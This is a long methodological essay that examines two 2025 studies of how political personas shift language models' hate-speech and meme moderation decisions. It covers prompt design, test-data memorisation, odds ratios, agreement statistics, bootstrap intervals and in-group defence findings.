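Suppose that a careful left-wing persona and a touchy one each flag 65 of 100 abusive posts about the left, but the careful persona flags 5 of 100 fair criticisms of the left and the touchy one flags 40. The two would look identical on the Queensland posts, but the touchy persona would silence a large share of the left's critics on a real platform. In-group defence is worrying partly because it might lead to this, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether it does.

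Bernardelle and colleagues argue that comparing personas avoids the problem of contested labels, because researchers can measure how far two personas differ without deciding which is right. That is a good reason to report differences, but a difference does not show whether one persona is too strict or the other too lenient, which a platform would need to know.

A balanced set would contain abuse and fair criticism of both sides, in equal numbers. The fair posts should be angry ones, because few personas would flag a polite remark about tax policy. The Hateful Memes collection offers a way to write them. For many hateful memes, its creators looked for the smallest change of picture or caption that made the meme harmless, and called the result a "benign confounder". A political version might turn "Republicans are vermin who wrecked our schools" into "Republicans wrecked our schools and should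 be ashamed". The party and the anger stay the same, and only the abuse goes. (A paired-post test does the reverse, keeping the abuse and swapping the party.)

Researchers could take some of the non-abusive posts from the Contextual Abuse Dataset instead of writing them all. It has 21,935 labels for neutral entries and a few for replies that object to abuse. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models label conversations, uses both kinds as non-abusive examples. Researchers would still have to find the neutral entries that criticise a political party, because the annotators did not record targets for neutral entries.

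*Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) describes another possible source, 3,000 tweets about the 2020 US presidential election. Lara Grimminger and Roman Klinger labelled each tweet for hateful language and for whether it favours or opposes a candidate. Tweets that oppose a candidate without hate are close to what is missing, though they concern individual politicians more than parties or voters. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues collected 4,600 posts by politicians from ruling and opposition blocs in 23 countries for *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026). The posts have no hate labels, and politicians probably write more cautiously than anonymous Reddit users.

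The annotators who label the new set should include people from both political sides, and the researchers should publish each annotator's vote. If left-wing and right-wing annotators disagree about a post, calling either answer an error would build one side's view into the test.

### What the prompt tells the model to do

The October prompt asks for the persona's opinion of a post and does not define hate speech. It also describes the model as an expert who identifies hate speech "according to specific guidelines", but no guidelines follow.

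The instruction to reflect the persona's "biases" and "sensitivity level" encourages the effects that the team wanted to measure. A model that shows bias in response may simply be following the instruction. "Sensitivity level" implies that people differ in how readily they see hate, which encourages the model to shift its threshold for judging a post hateful. The no-persona baseline necessarily lacks both the persona and these phrases, so comparing results with it mixes the effect of the persona with the effect of the instruction to be biased.

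The February prompt was milder and did not mention biases. It told the model to take on the persona's perspective, decide whether a meme was "harmful", and think carefully about how such a person would interpret it. The persona's politics made little difference to the decisions in that study and more in the October one. The wording is only one possible reason, because the team had also changed most of the models and posts.

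A serious objection to reading either study as evidence of political bias is that the model may be predicting how the persona would react. Its prediction that a socialist campaigner would find a post hateful could be correct even if the post breaks no rule. A political scientist who predicts that Republicans will object to a joke about Republicans has not shown bias, and neither has a model that makes the same prediction. On this view, the in-group defence in the larger models could be a sign of skill, since a better model should be better at imitating partisans.

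A moderation system acts on the label, whatever the reason for it. If an operator can get partisan decisions by adding a sentence about whose viewpoint to take, users risk being moderated that way even if the model has no political bias of its own.

Both arguments are sound because they concern different claims. The objection refutes the claim that the October experiment reveals the model's own judgement, but leaves intact the claim that the model is steerable. The reply is also limited, because few operators would ask for a partisan's biases and leave out the rules. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of what happens when a prompt combines a persona with a detailed policy.

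### One post, three wordings

The difference is clearer in an invented post that reads, "Republicans cut the school budget again. They are heartless liars and I hope they all lose in November." The persona is a lifelong Republican volunteer. The platform's rules prohibit threats, dehumanising comparisons and calls to take away a group's rights, but explicitly allow insults aimed at political parties.

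| Wording | Answer that follows the instruction | What a "hateful" label would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: "Would this person call the post hate speech?" | Depends on what such volunteers really think | Possibly a correct prediction |
| Rules in character: "You are this person. Apply these rules." | Not hateful | The persona may have overridden the rules |
| Rules alone: "Apply these rules." | Not hateful | The model has made a mistake without any persona |

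The Queensland prompt is closest to the prediction wording. To check the model's answers, researchers would have to ask real Republican volunteers about the post. Under the rules-in-character wording, each post has a right answer, so researchers can test whether a persona leads the model to break a policy. The volunteer might want to remove a post that the rules allow, so researchers should state in the prompt that the rules take priority.

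If the model makes a mistake when the prompt gives only the rules, role-play can't be the cause. One such mistake might still come from general strictness, so researchers would need to check whether the model also flags the same post about Democrats before calling the mistake political.

Running all three on the same posts would be inexpensive. If a persona changed the labels under the prediction wording but not when the prompt included rules, written policies would look like an effective safeguard. If the labels moved just as much with the rules, operators would have good reason to keep personas out of moderation prompts.

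### Memorised test data

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions and answers. Companies train models on huge amounts of material from the internet, where researchers publish most hate-speech datasets.

The results for Idefics3, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, suggest that this happened with the memes. In February 2025, it matched the labels for 90.8% of the Hateful Memes sample with personas and 91.9% without them. In October, it scored 61.2% with personas and 61.6% without them on 458 memes that the team described as unseen test samples. The margin of error for 458 memes is between 4 and 5 points, so chance can't explain a drop of 30 points. The October score is also poor in itself. The published precision and recall figures imply that about 45% of those memes were hateful, so always answering "not hateful" would have scored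 about 55%.

Memorisation is a likely explanation. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020) reports that the public training portion contains 8,500 of the 10,000 memes, so most of a random sample would come from it. In February, Idefics3 also beat the 84.7% that people achieved, which would be remarkable if such a small model were working out what each meme meant. Civelli and colleagues left the training portion out of their October study because they thought many models had probably seen it.

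It isn't established, though, because other things changed between the studies. The February prompt was about harm and allowed a one-word verdict, while the October prompt was about hate speech and required a structured answer with several fields. With personas, Idefics3 flagged only 10% to 13% of the October memes, far below the 45% that were hateful, so the new wording or format may have made it less likely to flag anything. The October memes may also have been harder to classify. Running one prompt on both the training memes and the held-out memes would separate these explanations.

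In February, Civelli and colleagues checked for memorisation by repeating the experiment on test memes whose labels they believed were not public. But they reported only how far the personas agreed with one another on those memes, not how often the personas were right. Personas can agree whether or not the model remembers the labels, so their agreement can't rule out memorisation.

The check is more useful for testing whether memorisation hid an effect of politics in the February study. If a model remembers the official answer, a persona has little room to change it. But personas from different political quadrants agreed almost as much on the test memes (a kappa of 0.828) as on the main sample (0.851), so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole reason that politics mattered so little.

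The models could also have memorised the written posts. The 10,000 Hate-Identity posts came from the dataset's test portion, but Yoder and colleagues built that portion in 2022 from collections that other researchers had already published with labels. The Contextual Abuse Dataset has been public since 2021. There is less sign of memorisation here, because the text models left a large share of the political posts unflagged. Using newly written posts, or posts from after a model's training ended, would remove the doubt.

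## Measuring how a persona changes decisions

A persona can make a model flag many more posts without changing its accuracy. In a hypothetical test, a model judges 1,000 posts, of which 300 are hateful. With persona A, it catches 210 of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 80 harmless ones. With persona B, it catches 240 and wrongly flags 110.

| | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 210 | 240 |
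| Hateful posts missed | 90 | 60 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 80 | 110 |
| Harmless posts left alone | 620 | 590 |
| Accuracy | 830/1,000 = 83% | 830/1,000 = 83% |
| Precision | 210/290 = 72% | 240/350 = 69% |
| Recall | 210/300 = 70% | 240/300 = 80% |
| Detection rate | 290/1,000 = 29% | 350/1,000 = 35% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that match the human labels. It is the same for both personas even though B flags 60 more posts, because B correctly flags 30 more harmful posts but also wrongly flags 30 more harmless ones.

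The other three measures show the difference. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the model flags. The detection rate is the share of all posts that the model flags. It doesn't depend on the human labels, so it can't show which persona is closer to the truth. The Queensland political posts are all labelled "hateful", so for them recall, accuracy and detection rate are the same number, and precision is always 100%.

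These measures can also be used to check published results. Precision times detection rate equals recall times the share of posts that are hateful, because both products give the share of posts that are hateful and flagged. For Llama 3.1 8B with authoritarian-right personas, Civelli and colleagues report a precision of 0.515, a detection rate of 0.289 and a recall of 0.687. These figures imply that about 22% of the 10,000 Hate-Identity posts were hateful, although the share in the whole collection is 30%. A program that never flagged anything would therefore have been about 78% accurate, and the three text models scored between 77% and 81%. Because these scores are so close to that baseline, stable accuracy is weak evidence that a persona has no effect.

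### Odds ratios

Researchers often compare two detection rates with an odds ratio. The odds are the number of posts flagged divided by the number not flagged. If a left-wing persona flags 60% of a set of posts, its odds are 60/40 = 1.5. If a right-wing persona flags 40% of them, its odds are 40/60 = 0.67. The odds ratio is 1.5/0.67 = 2.25. In general, for detection rates L and R:

odds ratio = [L/(1 − L)] ÷ [R/(1 − R)]

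A result of 1 means the personas flag equally often. A result above 1 means the left-wing persona flags more often, and a result below 1 means the right-wing persona does.

It is easy to read 2.25 as "2.25 times as many posts", but 60% is only 1.5 times 40%. Richardson, Dwan and Kanellopoulou (2023), in *Measuring dichotomous outcomes using risk ratios, odds ratios, and the risk difference*, warn that the two kinds of ratio differ most when the event is common. Flagging is common in a test set made up of abuse, so the warning applies here. The same odds ratio can also stand for very different numbers of posts:

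| Left-wing persona flags | Right-wing persona flags | Odds ratio | Extra posts flagged per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 2.25 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 80% | 2.25 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 4.7% | 2.25 | 530 |

An advantage of the odds ratio is that it gives the same size of difference whether the researcher counts the posts a persona flags or the posts it misses. A ratio of plain rates can look small or large depending on which is counted. If one persona flags 90% of posts and another flags 80%, the first flags only 1.125 times as many but misses half as many. The odds ratio is 2.25 for flagging and its reciprocal, 1/2.25, for missing.

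### Telling a threshold shift from in-group defence

If a left-wing persona flags more attacks on the left than a right-wing persona does, there are two possible reasons. It may flag more of everything, which is a threshold shift, or it may be especially quick to flag attacks on its own side, which is in-group defence. Civelli and colleagues report a separate odds ratio for each target group, and a reader can compare these by dividing one by another:

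ratio of odds ratios = (odds ratio for attacks on the left) ÷ (odds ratio for attacks on the right)

This ratio is only a reading aid, and the Queensland paper does not report it. A ratio of 1 means there is no partisan asymmetry between the personas. A ratio above 1 means that each persona, compared with the other, leans towards protecting its own side. The three models below are invented. Each pair of percentages gives the left-wing persona's detection rate first, then the right-wing persona's.

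| Model | Attacks on the left | Odds ratio | Attacks on the right | Odds ratio | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60%, 50% | 1.5 | 50%, 40% | 1.5 | 1 |
| Y | 60%, 50% | 1.5 | 50%, 60% | 0.67 | 2.25 |
| Z | 75%, 50% | 3 | 60%, 50% | 1.5 | 2 |

Both of Model X's personas flag attacks on the left more often than attacks on the right, by 10 percentage points. The left-wing persona flags 60% of attacks on the left and 50% of attacks on the right, which could be mistaken for in-group defence without the right-wing persona's results for comparison. The attacks on the left may be nastier, or the model may have a default leaning, which a comparison between personas can't detect.

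Model Y shows in-group defence with no general shift in threshold. Model Z shows in-group defence and a general shift, and a reader who noticed only that both odds ratios were above 1 would miss the in-group defence.

The ratio can also mislead when one set of posts gets flagged much more often than the other. *Distributional interaction* (Campbell, Gatto and Schwartz, 2005) gives a medical example that applies directly here. Suppose the left-wing persona flags 75% of attacks on the left and 30% of attacks on the right, while the right-wing persona flags 25% and 10%. The left-wing persona flags three times as many posts in both cases, so by that measure there is no asymmetry. But the odds ratios are 9.0 for attacks on the left and 3.9 for attacks on the right, so the ratio between them is 2.3.

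Both answers are valid because "equal treatment" means something different on each scale, so researchers should publish all four detection rates. The evidence is strongest when the direction reverses, as in model Y, because the asymmetry then appears on every scale. Even then, researchers need to compare each persona with the no-persona baseline to tell which one is responsible.

### Agreement between two personas

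Two personas could each flag 300 of 1,000 posts without flagging a single post in common. To see whether they make the same decisions, researchers measure agreement, the share of posts to which both give the same label. Some agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both try to remove it with the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

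The two measures differ only in how they calculate chance agreement. If the personas' detection rates are p₁ and p₂, and π is the average of the two, Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, give these formulas for two labels:

- Kappa: chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)
- AC1: chance agreement = 2π(1 − π)

In kappa, chance agreement is the agreement we would see if each persona flagged posts at random at its own usual rate. Kilem Gwet, the statistician who proposed AC1, counted agreement as chance only when at least one rater is guessing. A guess between two labels produces agreement half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet approximated it with 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when the labels split evenly and 0 when every post gets the same label. Chance agreement in AC1 is half of that, 2π(1 − π), which never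 exceeds 0.5.

When the labels split evenly, the two measures give the same answer. When nearly every post gets the same label, they can be far apart, as in these two invented sets of 1,000 posts:

| | Labels split evenly | Nearly all "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Posts each persona flags | 500 | 40 |
| Posts both flag | 475 | 15 |
| Posts only one flags | 50 | 50 |
| Posts neither flags | 475 | 935 |
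| Observed agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Chance agreement, kappa | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Chance agreement, AC1 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| AC1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The results were very similar for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that judged the hateful memes. For pairs of personas from the same political quadrant, its average kappa was 0.414 and its average AC1 was 0.930. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, a kappa of 0.414 counts as "moderate" agreement, while 0.930 would be "almost perfect".

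This is because the model flagged very few memes. The published averages imply that a typical persona flagged about 19 of the 458 memes, and that two personas from the same quadrant shared only about 8 flagged memes. They agreed on about 95% of the memes, but nearly all of that agreement was on memes that neither flagged.

Honda and Ohyama's formula gives an AC1 of about 0.95 for these averages, but the published value is 0.930. Every AC1 score that Civelli and colleagues report for the political posts is within about 0.001 of the value we would get if we fixed chance agreement at one half regardless of the detection rates. Their software may have calculated a simpler measure than the one in their appendix. The difference is too small to affect the contrast with kappa.

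*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, notes that recent studies with very uneven labels have reported AC1 alongside kappa. Reporting both is better than switching from one to the other because, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, researchers do not observe chance agreement. They derive it from an assumption about how people would label without any real agreement, so a study that switches measures is answering a different question.

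Kappa is usually the more relevant measure for moderation, because it matters whether two personas would take down the same posts. But so few memes are flagged that a handful of decisions can change kappa substantially. Publishing the number of posts that both personas flag would help, because that count requires no assumption about chance agreement.

### Why small p-values say little here

Civelli and colleagues tested whether personas from the same quadrant agree more than personas from different quadrants. For every model and set of posts, the p-value was below 0.001, meaning that a difference at least as large as the observed one would have less than a 0.1% chance of appearing if there were no real difference. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average kappa was 0.414 within quadrants and 0.398 between them, a difference of 0.016.

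An effect size measures how large a difference is, which a p-value does not. The Queensland team used Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values, and got 0.065. If the values follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen pair from the same quadrant would agree more than a randomly chosen pair from different quadrants about 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

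The p-value is so small because the test treats every pair of personas as a separate piece of evidence. The 400 personas form 400 × 399/2 = 79,800 pairs, with 19,800 within a quadrant and 60,000 between quadrants. But each persona belongs to 399 pairs, so if one has an odd description and flags almost everything, it lowers 399 agreement scores. All the personas also judge the same 458 memes, so an unusual meme can affect every score. The team used the standard Mann–Whitney U test, which assumes that the scores are independent, even though they are not.

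With two groups of 200 independent values, a d of 0.065 would give a p-value of about 0.5. That isn't the correct p-value for the Queensland data either, because an odd persona lowers the average agreement both within and between quadrants. Some of the error therefore cancels out, but only a new analysis of the individual decisions could show how much.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns generally that large samples of related data easily produce significant results. Even a sound significance test doesn't show whether an effect is large. In their hate-speech experiment, Debevc and colleagues found that every prompt feature they varied had a significant effect in every model, and the largest combined p-value was 6 × 10⁻²¹, but they describe the effects of political personas as modest.

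### What to report instead

Cohen's d is a better guide than the p-value, but it can also mislead, because it depends on how much agreement varies across pairs. If all pairs agree on between 94.9% and 95.2% of posts, a gap of 0.1 percentage points could produce a large d while affecting one post in a thousand.

The number of posts affected per 10,000 is easier to interpret. In the opening example, persona B flags 600 more posts per 10,000 than persona A. This is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If model Y reviewed equal numbers of attacks on the left and the right, its two personas would flag the same number of posts, but at least 10% of their decisions would differ. Researchers should therefore report the number of changed decisions as well as the net change.

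The figure also needs a realistic mix of posts. A difference of 10 percentage points on a test set of political abuse comes to 1,000 posts per 10,000. On a platform where only 100 posts in 10,000 attack a political group, the same difference would affect about 10 of them.

Each of these figures needs an interval showing how much it might change with other personas and posts. The bootstrap can provide one by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data and recalculating the figure. Drawing individual decisions makes the interval far too narrow. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) showed this for data in which the same people rate many of the same items.

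Suppose 400 personas judge 688 posts and flag half of them on average. Treating the 275,200 decisions as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. But if the flagging rate has a standard deviation of 10 points across personas and 30 points across posts, the margin is about 2.4 points, some 13 times as wide, mainly because there are only 688 posts. Comparing two personas on the same posts cancels out some of this variation, and the right kind of resampling accounts for that automatically.

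Owen's method draws whole personas and whole posts:

1. Draw 200 left-wing and 200 right-wing personas at random, allowing repeats.
2. Draw 688 posts in the same way.
3. Take the decisions of the drawn personas on the drawn posts. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains how to count the repeats: if a persona comes up twice and a post three times, that decision counts six times.
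4. Recalculate the measure, such as the ratio of odds ratios.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

No bootstrap is exact for such data, but Owen found that this one makes the interval slightly too wide, which is safer than making it too narrow. The bootstrap can draw the same persona twice, and the two copies would agree perfectly, so researchers should leave those pairs out when they calculate agreement scores.

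Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tried a similar approach on safety ratings from 123 people who each rated the same 350 conversations. In one comparison of two simulated models, the p-value was 0.019 when they ignored that each person had rated many conversations, and 0.045 when they accounted for it. The persona data have the same layout, because every persona judges every post.

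Researchers can test whether politics has any effect on decisions by randomly shuffling the "left" and "right" labels among the personas while keeping each persona's decisions intact. After each shuffle, they recalculate the gap between agreement within sides and agreement across them. After 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produced a gap at least as large as the real one. Because the shuffled data contain the same personas and posts, a persona that appears in 399 pairs no longer makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) similarly used 10,000 shuffles to test whether personas shift a model's stated values as they would shift a person's.

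A small p-value from this test would indicate that the two groups of personas behave differently, but the difference could be due to their occupations rather than their politics. If each persona has a left-wing and a right-wing version, researchers can rule out occupation as the cause by swapping the political labels within each pair instead of across all personas.

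## What the experiments found

The two Queensland studies of 2025 reached nearly opposite conclusions. In February, the team reported that a persona's politics barely affected which memes a model classified as harmful, but in October they reported that political personas introduce systematic bias into moderation. Yet the one model tested in both studies produced almost the same results each time. The best evidence of bias comes from a test found only in the October study, which used posts attacking political groups.

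### February 2025: sixty personas and one model

Earlier research had shown that training a model further on partisan text changes how it judges hate speech. In the February study, Civelli and colleagues hoped to find that personas, which take far fewer resources, could produce a similar variety of viewpoints. They had Idefics3 adopt 60 personas, 15 from each quadrant of the political compass, and judge 1,000 items from Hateful Memes and 1,000 from MMHS150K with each persona. They then calculated kappa for all 1,770 pairs of personas.

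If politics mattered, two personas from the same quadrant should agree more than two from different quadrants, and they did, but only slightly. On Hateful Memes, the average kappa was 0.863 within quadrants and 0.851 between them. On MMHS150K, it was 0.817 and 0.806. Individual pairs varied far more, from about 0.52 to 0.97, and both the best-matched and the worst-matched pairs included political opponents as well as allies. The persona descriptions did affect the model's decisions, but the quadrant had little to do with the differences.

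The team then tried to strengthen the politics. They took 20 personas from each economic extreme and added to the prompt that the persona was politically "left leaning" or "right leaning". These are the average kappas:

| Collection | Two right-wing personas | Two left-wing personas | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.906 | 0.879 | 0.875 |
| MMHS150K | 0.859 | 0.849 | 0.807 |

On Hateful Memes, left-wing personas agreed with right-wing ones about as often as with each other. On MMHS150K, the gap between same-side and opposite-side pairs was nearly 0.05, about four times the gap without labels. The team suggested that political differences showed more on this dataset because its tweets are more varied and harder to judge. They still concluded that political ideology had "minimal impact on hate speech detection", and suggested that a model's judgements about hate may be too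 deeply embedded in its training for a prompt to change.

One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion. The result for the labelled personas on MMHS150K is evidence against it, but is also weak because it rests on 40 personas and unreliable human labels. The February data support the narrower conclusion that choosing personas by their questionnaire scores made almost no difference to how Idefics3 judged these memes.

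### October 2025: similar accuracy, different thresholds

In the October study, Civelli and colleagues had three text models judge the Hate-Identity posts and three models that can read images judge the memes.

Adding a persona hardly changed accuracy in five of the six models. Qwen2.5 32B matched the human labels on 80.8% of posts without a persona and on 81.3% with one, averaged over all personas. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.3%. That is little better than the roughly 55% that a program would score on these memes if it never flagged anything, though the team called the changes negligible for all six models.

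The detection rates vary more. The table gives the percentage of posts or memes that each model flagged, by the persona's quadrant. Civelli and colleagues did not publish the rates without a persona, so the last column contains estimates calculated from the published accuracy, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the share of posts that were hateful. The same calculation reproduces the published rates with personas to within half a percentage point.

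| Model | Authoritarian right | Authoritarian left | Libertarian right | Libertarian left | No persona (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 30.2 | 31.3 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 29.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 32.5 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.5 | 34.7 | 35.2 | 36.7 | 36 |
| Idefics3 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.8 | 12.9 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.2 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 48.6 | 48.1 | 45.1 | 53.2 | unclear |

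Llama 3.1 70B is the clearest case among the text models. Its libertarian-left personas flagged 36.7% of posts and its authoritarian-right personas 31.5%, a difference of 520 posts per 10,000. The libertarian-left personas caught many more of the hateful posts, with a recall of 0.835 compared with 0.738, but their precision was slightly lower, at 0.495 compared with 0.511. Of the 520 extra flags, about 210 were correct according to the human labels and about 310 were wrong. Accuracy was only one percentage point lower. Whether the extra flags are an improvement depends on how a platform weighs missed abuse against wrongly flagged posts.

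This is a threshold shift, and it appears in some form in every model. In their summary, Civelli and colleagues write that left-leaning personas are more likely to label content harmful, which is true on average but omits several exceptions. The libertarian-left personas flagged the most in five of the six models, but in Qwen2.5-VL-7B the libertarian-right personas did. In all three Qwen models, the authoritarian-left personas flagged slightly less than the authoritarian-right ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the libertarian-right personas flagged less than any other group, although the team describes libertarian personas as consistently quicker to flag.

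On average across the quadrants, left-wing personas flagged more content than right-wing ones in five of the six models, and libertarian personas flagged more than authoritarian ones in all six. Social views therefore seem to matter at least as much as economic ones. The questionnaire counts socially liberal answers as libertarian, and people who give those answers may well be quicker to object to attacks on minorities, which would help explain why libertarian personas flagged more.

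In the two larger text models, the libertarian-left personas flagged about as often as the model did with no persona, and most of the spread came from other personas flagging less. This fits the questionnaire results, in which large models are already on the libertarian left without a persona, so a libertarian-left persona changes little. But in Llama 3.1 8B every group of personas flagged less than the model did without one, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B personas of any kind cut flagging from about 22% of memes to between 3% and 6%. This suggests that in those two models, adding a persona and the instruction to share its biases affected flagging more than the persona's politics did.

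### Nearly the same gap, read two ways

The October study also repeated the February comparison of personas within and between quadrants. These are the average kappas from both:

| Model and study | Within quadrants | Between quadrants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3, February | 0.863 | 0.851 | 0.012 |
| Idefics3, October | 0.863 | 0.843 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, October | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.010 |
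| Qwen2.5 32B, October | 0.856 | 0.828 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, October | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, October | 0.414 | 0.398 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, October | 0.859 | 0.832 | 0.027 |

For Idefics3, the October result is close to the one the team had described as showing minimal impact. Two personas from the same quadrant gave the same label to 97.1% of the memes, and two from different quadrants did so for 96.7%, a difference of about two memes out of 458.

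The main changes were the scale of the experiment and how the team interpreted it. They increased the number of personas from 60 to 400 and the number of pairs from 1,770 to 79,800. They also added significance tests, but with so many overlapping pairs, even a tiny gap will be statistically significant. Some of the five models they added showed larger gaps. The team's aim had also changed. In February, they wanted personas to produce varied judgements, so a small effect was disappointing. By October, they were looking for bias that a persona might introduce, and they treated a small but consistent effect as a warning. Both interpretations are reasonable, but someone who read only the two abstracts would think the model had behaved differently.

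The October gap for Llama 3.1 70B is larger, though still modest. Two of its personas disagreed on about 5.9% of posts when they came from the same quadrant and about 7.7% when they came from different quadrants. Disagreement was highest, at 9.6%, between authoritarian-right and libertarian-left personas, as expected if politics were responsible. That would be a great many posts on a large platform, but most of the disagreement also occurs between personas from the same quadrant.

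The authoritarian-left personas don't fit this account. In all three text models, they agreed more with libertarian-right personas, their supposed opposites, than with one another. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, kappa was 0.862 with the libertarian-right personas and 0.851 within the group. This adds to the suspicion that the selection method grouped personas with no shared politics, which would make the average gap between quadrants look smaller than it should.

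The paper gives two sets of agreement figures for Qwen2.5-VL-32B that don't match. The summary reports 0.859 within quadrants and 0.832 between them, but the detailed results average about 0.66 and 0.61. Both sets show higher agreement within quadrants, so that finding is probably right, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

These results alone would not have justified a much stronger conclusion than the February one. The gap for the labelled personas on MMHS150K was already wider than the gap for any of the six models in October on general hate speech and memes. The new evidence comes from the posts about politics.

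### Attacks on the left and on the right

For the 688 political posts, Civelli and colleagues used only the three text models, with personas from the economic left and right. The table shows how often the personas detected attacks on the two main American parties, with the left-wing personas' rate first in each pair and the right-wing personas' second. The last column is the odds ratio for Democrats divided by the one for Republicans.

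| Model | Attacks on Democrats | Odds ratio | Attacks on Republicans | Odds ratio | Ratio of odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8%, 41.5% | 1.709 | 51.2%, 40.6% | 1.536 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 49.8%, 44.4% | 1.240 | 45.1%, 51.4% | 0.776 | 1.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.9%, 49.0% | 1.925 | 55.5%, 68.0% | 0.589 | 3.27 |

The personas mostly shifted Llama 3.1 8B's threshold for flagging content. Its left-wing personas flagged more attacks on every group in the test, including conservatives and right-wingers. They were only slightly more likely to flag attacks on Democrats than their general tendency to flag would predict (a ratio of 1.11).

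The two larger models showed in-group defence. Left-wing personas flagged more attacks on Democrats than right-wing personas did, and right-wing personas flagged more attacks on Republicans. In Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was about 16 of every 100 attacks on Democrats and about 12 of every 100 attacks on Republicans. This is the strongest finding in either study because the direction of the difference reverses with the party attacked.

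It also holds for other political groups. The same ratio for two more pairs of targets gives:

| Targets compared | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 1.11 | 1.60 | 3.27 |
| Left-wingers and right-wingers | 1.20 | 2.23 | 4.11 |
| Liberals and conservatives | 1.21 | 2.67 | 3.01 |

The reversal appears in every row for both larger models, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the targets chosen. Qwen2.5 32B looks about half as partisan as Llama 3.1 70B when the targets are the two parties, and nearly as partisan when they are liberals and conservatives. Some of that variation is probably due to chance, since attacks on the three right-wing groups together make up at most about 200 of the 688 entries.

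Odds ratios pooled over all the posts are misleading because most of the posts attack the left. The pooled ratios are 2.02 for Llama 3.1 8B, 1.45 for Qwen2.5 32B and 1.65 for Llama 3.1 70B, which makes the smallest model look the most political.

It is harder to say which personas are responsible. In Llama 3.1 70B, the right-wing personas flagged 76% of attacks on right-wingers but only 41% of attacks on left-wingers, while the left-wing personas flagged 63% and 61%. If the two sets of posts were equally harsh, these rates suggest that only the right-wing personas are partisan. But if the posts about right-wingers were harsher, an impartial judge would flag more of them, and the left-wing personas' nearly equal rates would be a sign of favouritism. The team published no baseline for these posts that could help settle this.

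Politics also accounts for a minority of the disagreement between personas. Two Llama 3.1 70B personas from the same side gave different labels to about 21% of the political posts, and two from opposite sides to about 30%. On 96% of the posts, at least one of the 400 personas dissented. Moderation decisions made by a single left-wing persona would therefore depend a good deal on which left-wing persona was chosen.

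In the University of Queensland announcement, Demartini says models judged "criticism" of their own side more harshly. This claim is broader than the finding, because the test contained only abuse.

### Are larger models more partisan?

Civelli and colleagues write that in-group defence appears to grow with model size, and warn that larger models may bring stronger bias. If they are right, the problem will get worse as platforms adopt more capable models. Their results fit the claim. The ratio for Democrats and Republicans rises from 1.11 at 8 billion parameters to 1.60 at 32 billion and 3.27 at 70 billion, and the gap in agreement on general hate speech rises in the same order.

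Three models from two companies are weak evidence of a trend, though. Qwen2.5 32B differs from the Llama models in training data and methods as well as size, and Civelli and colleagues acknowledge that such differences limit the comparison. The announcement omits this caution and quotes Demartini as saying that models "encode ideological 'in-groups' more distinctly" as they get better at adopting personas.

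Only the two Llama models allow a comparison within one family of text models. The difference between them is large on all three pairs of targets and is unlikely to come from chance alone. But part of it may come from the personas, which differed between the two models and were probably more extreme for the larger one.

The vision models include a second pair from one family, Qwen2.5-VL at 7 and 32 billion parameters. The larger model showed a bigger gap in agreement relative to the spread of its scores, with a Cohen's d of 0.373, compared with 0.065 for the smaller one. This comparison adds little, because the smaller model flagged almost nothing when it had a persona, the larger model's figures are the ones that don't match, and neither model judged attacks on political groups.

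Research from outside Queensland gives some support to the idea that larger models follow political personas better. Debevc and colleagues found that personas' answers to the questionnaire spread further apart as model size increased, in both the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Because they tested four sizes in each family, they call this a descriptive pattern rather than a general law. The same personas had only modest effects on hate-speech judgements, in a test that included no political parties. A model whose questionnaire answers shift more with a persona will therefore not necessarily change its moderation decisions to a similar degree.

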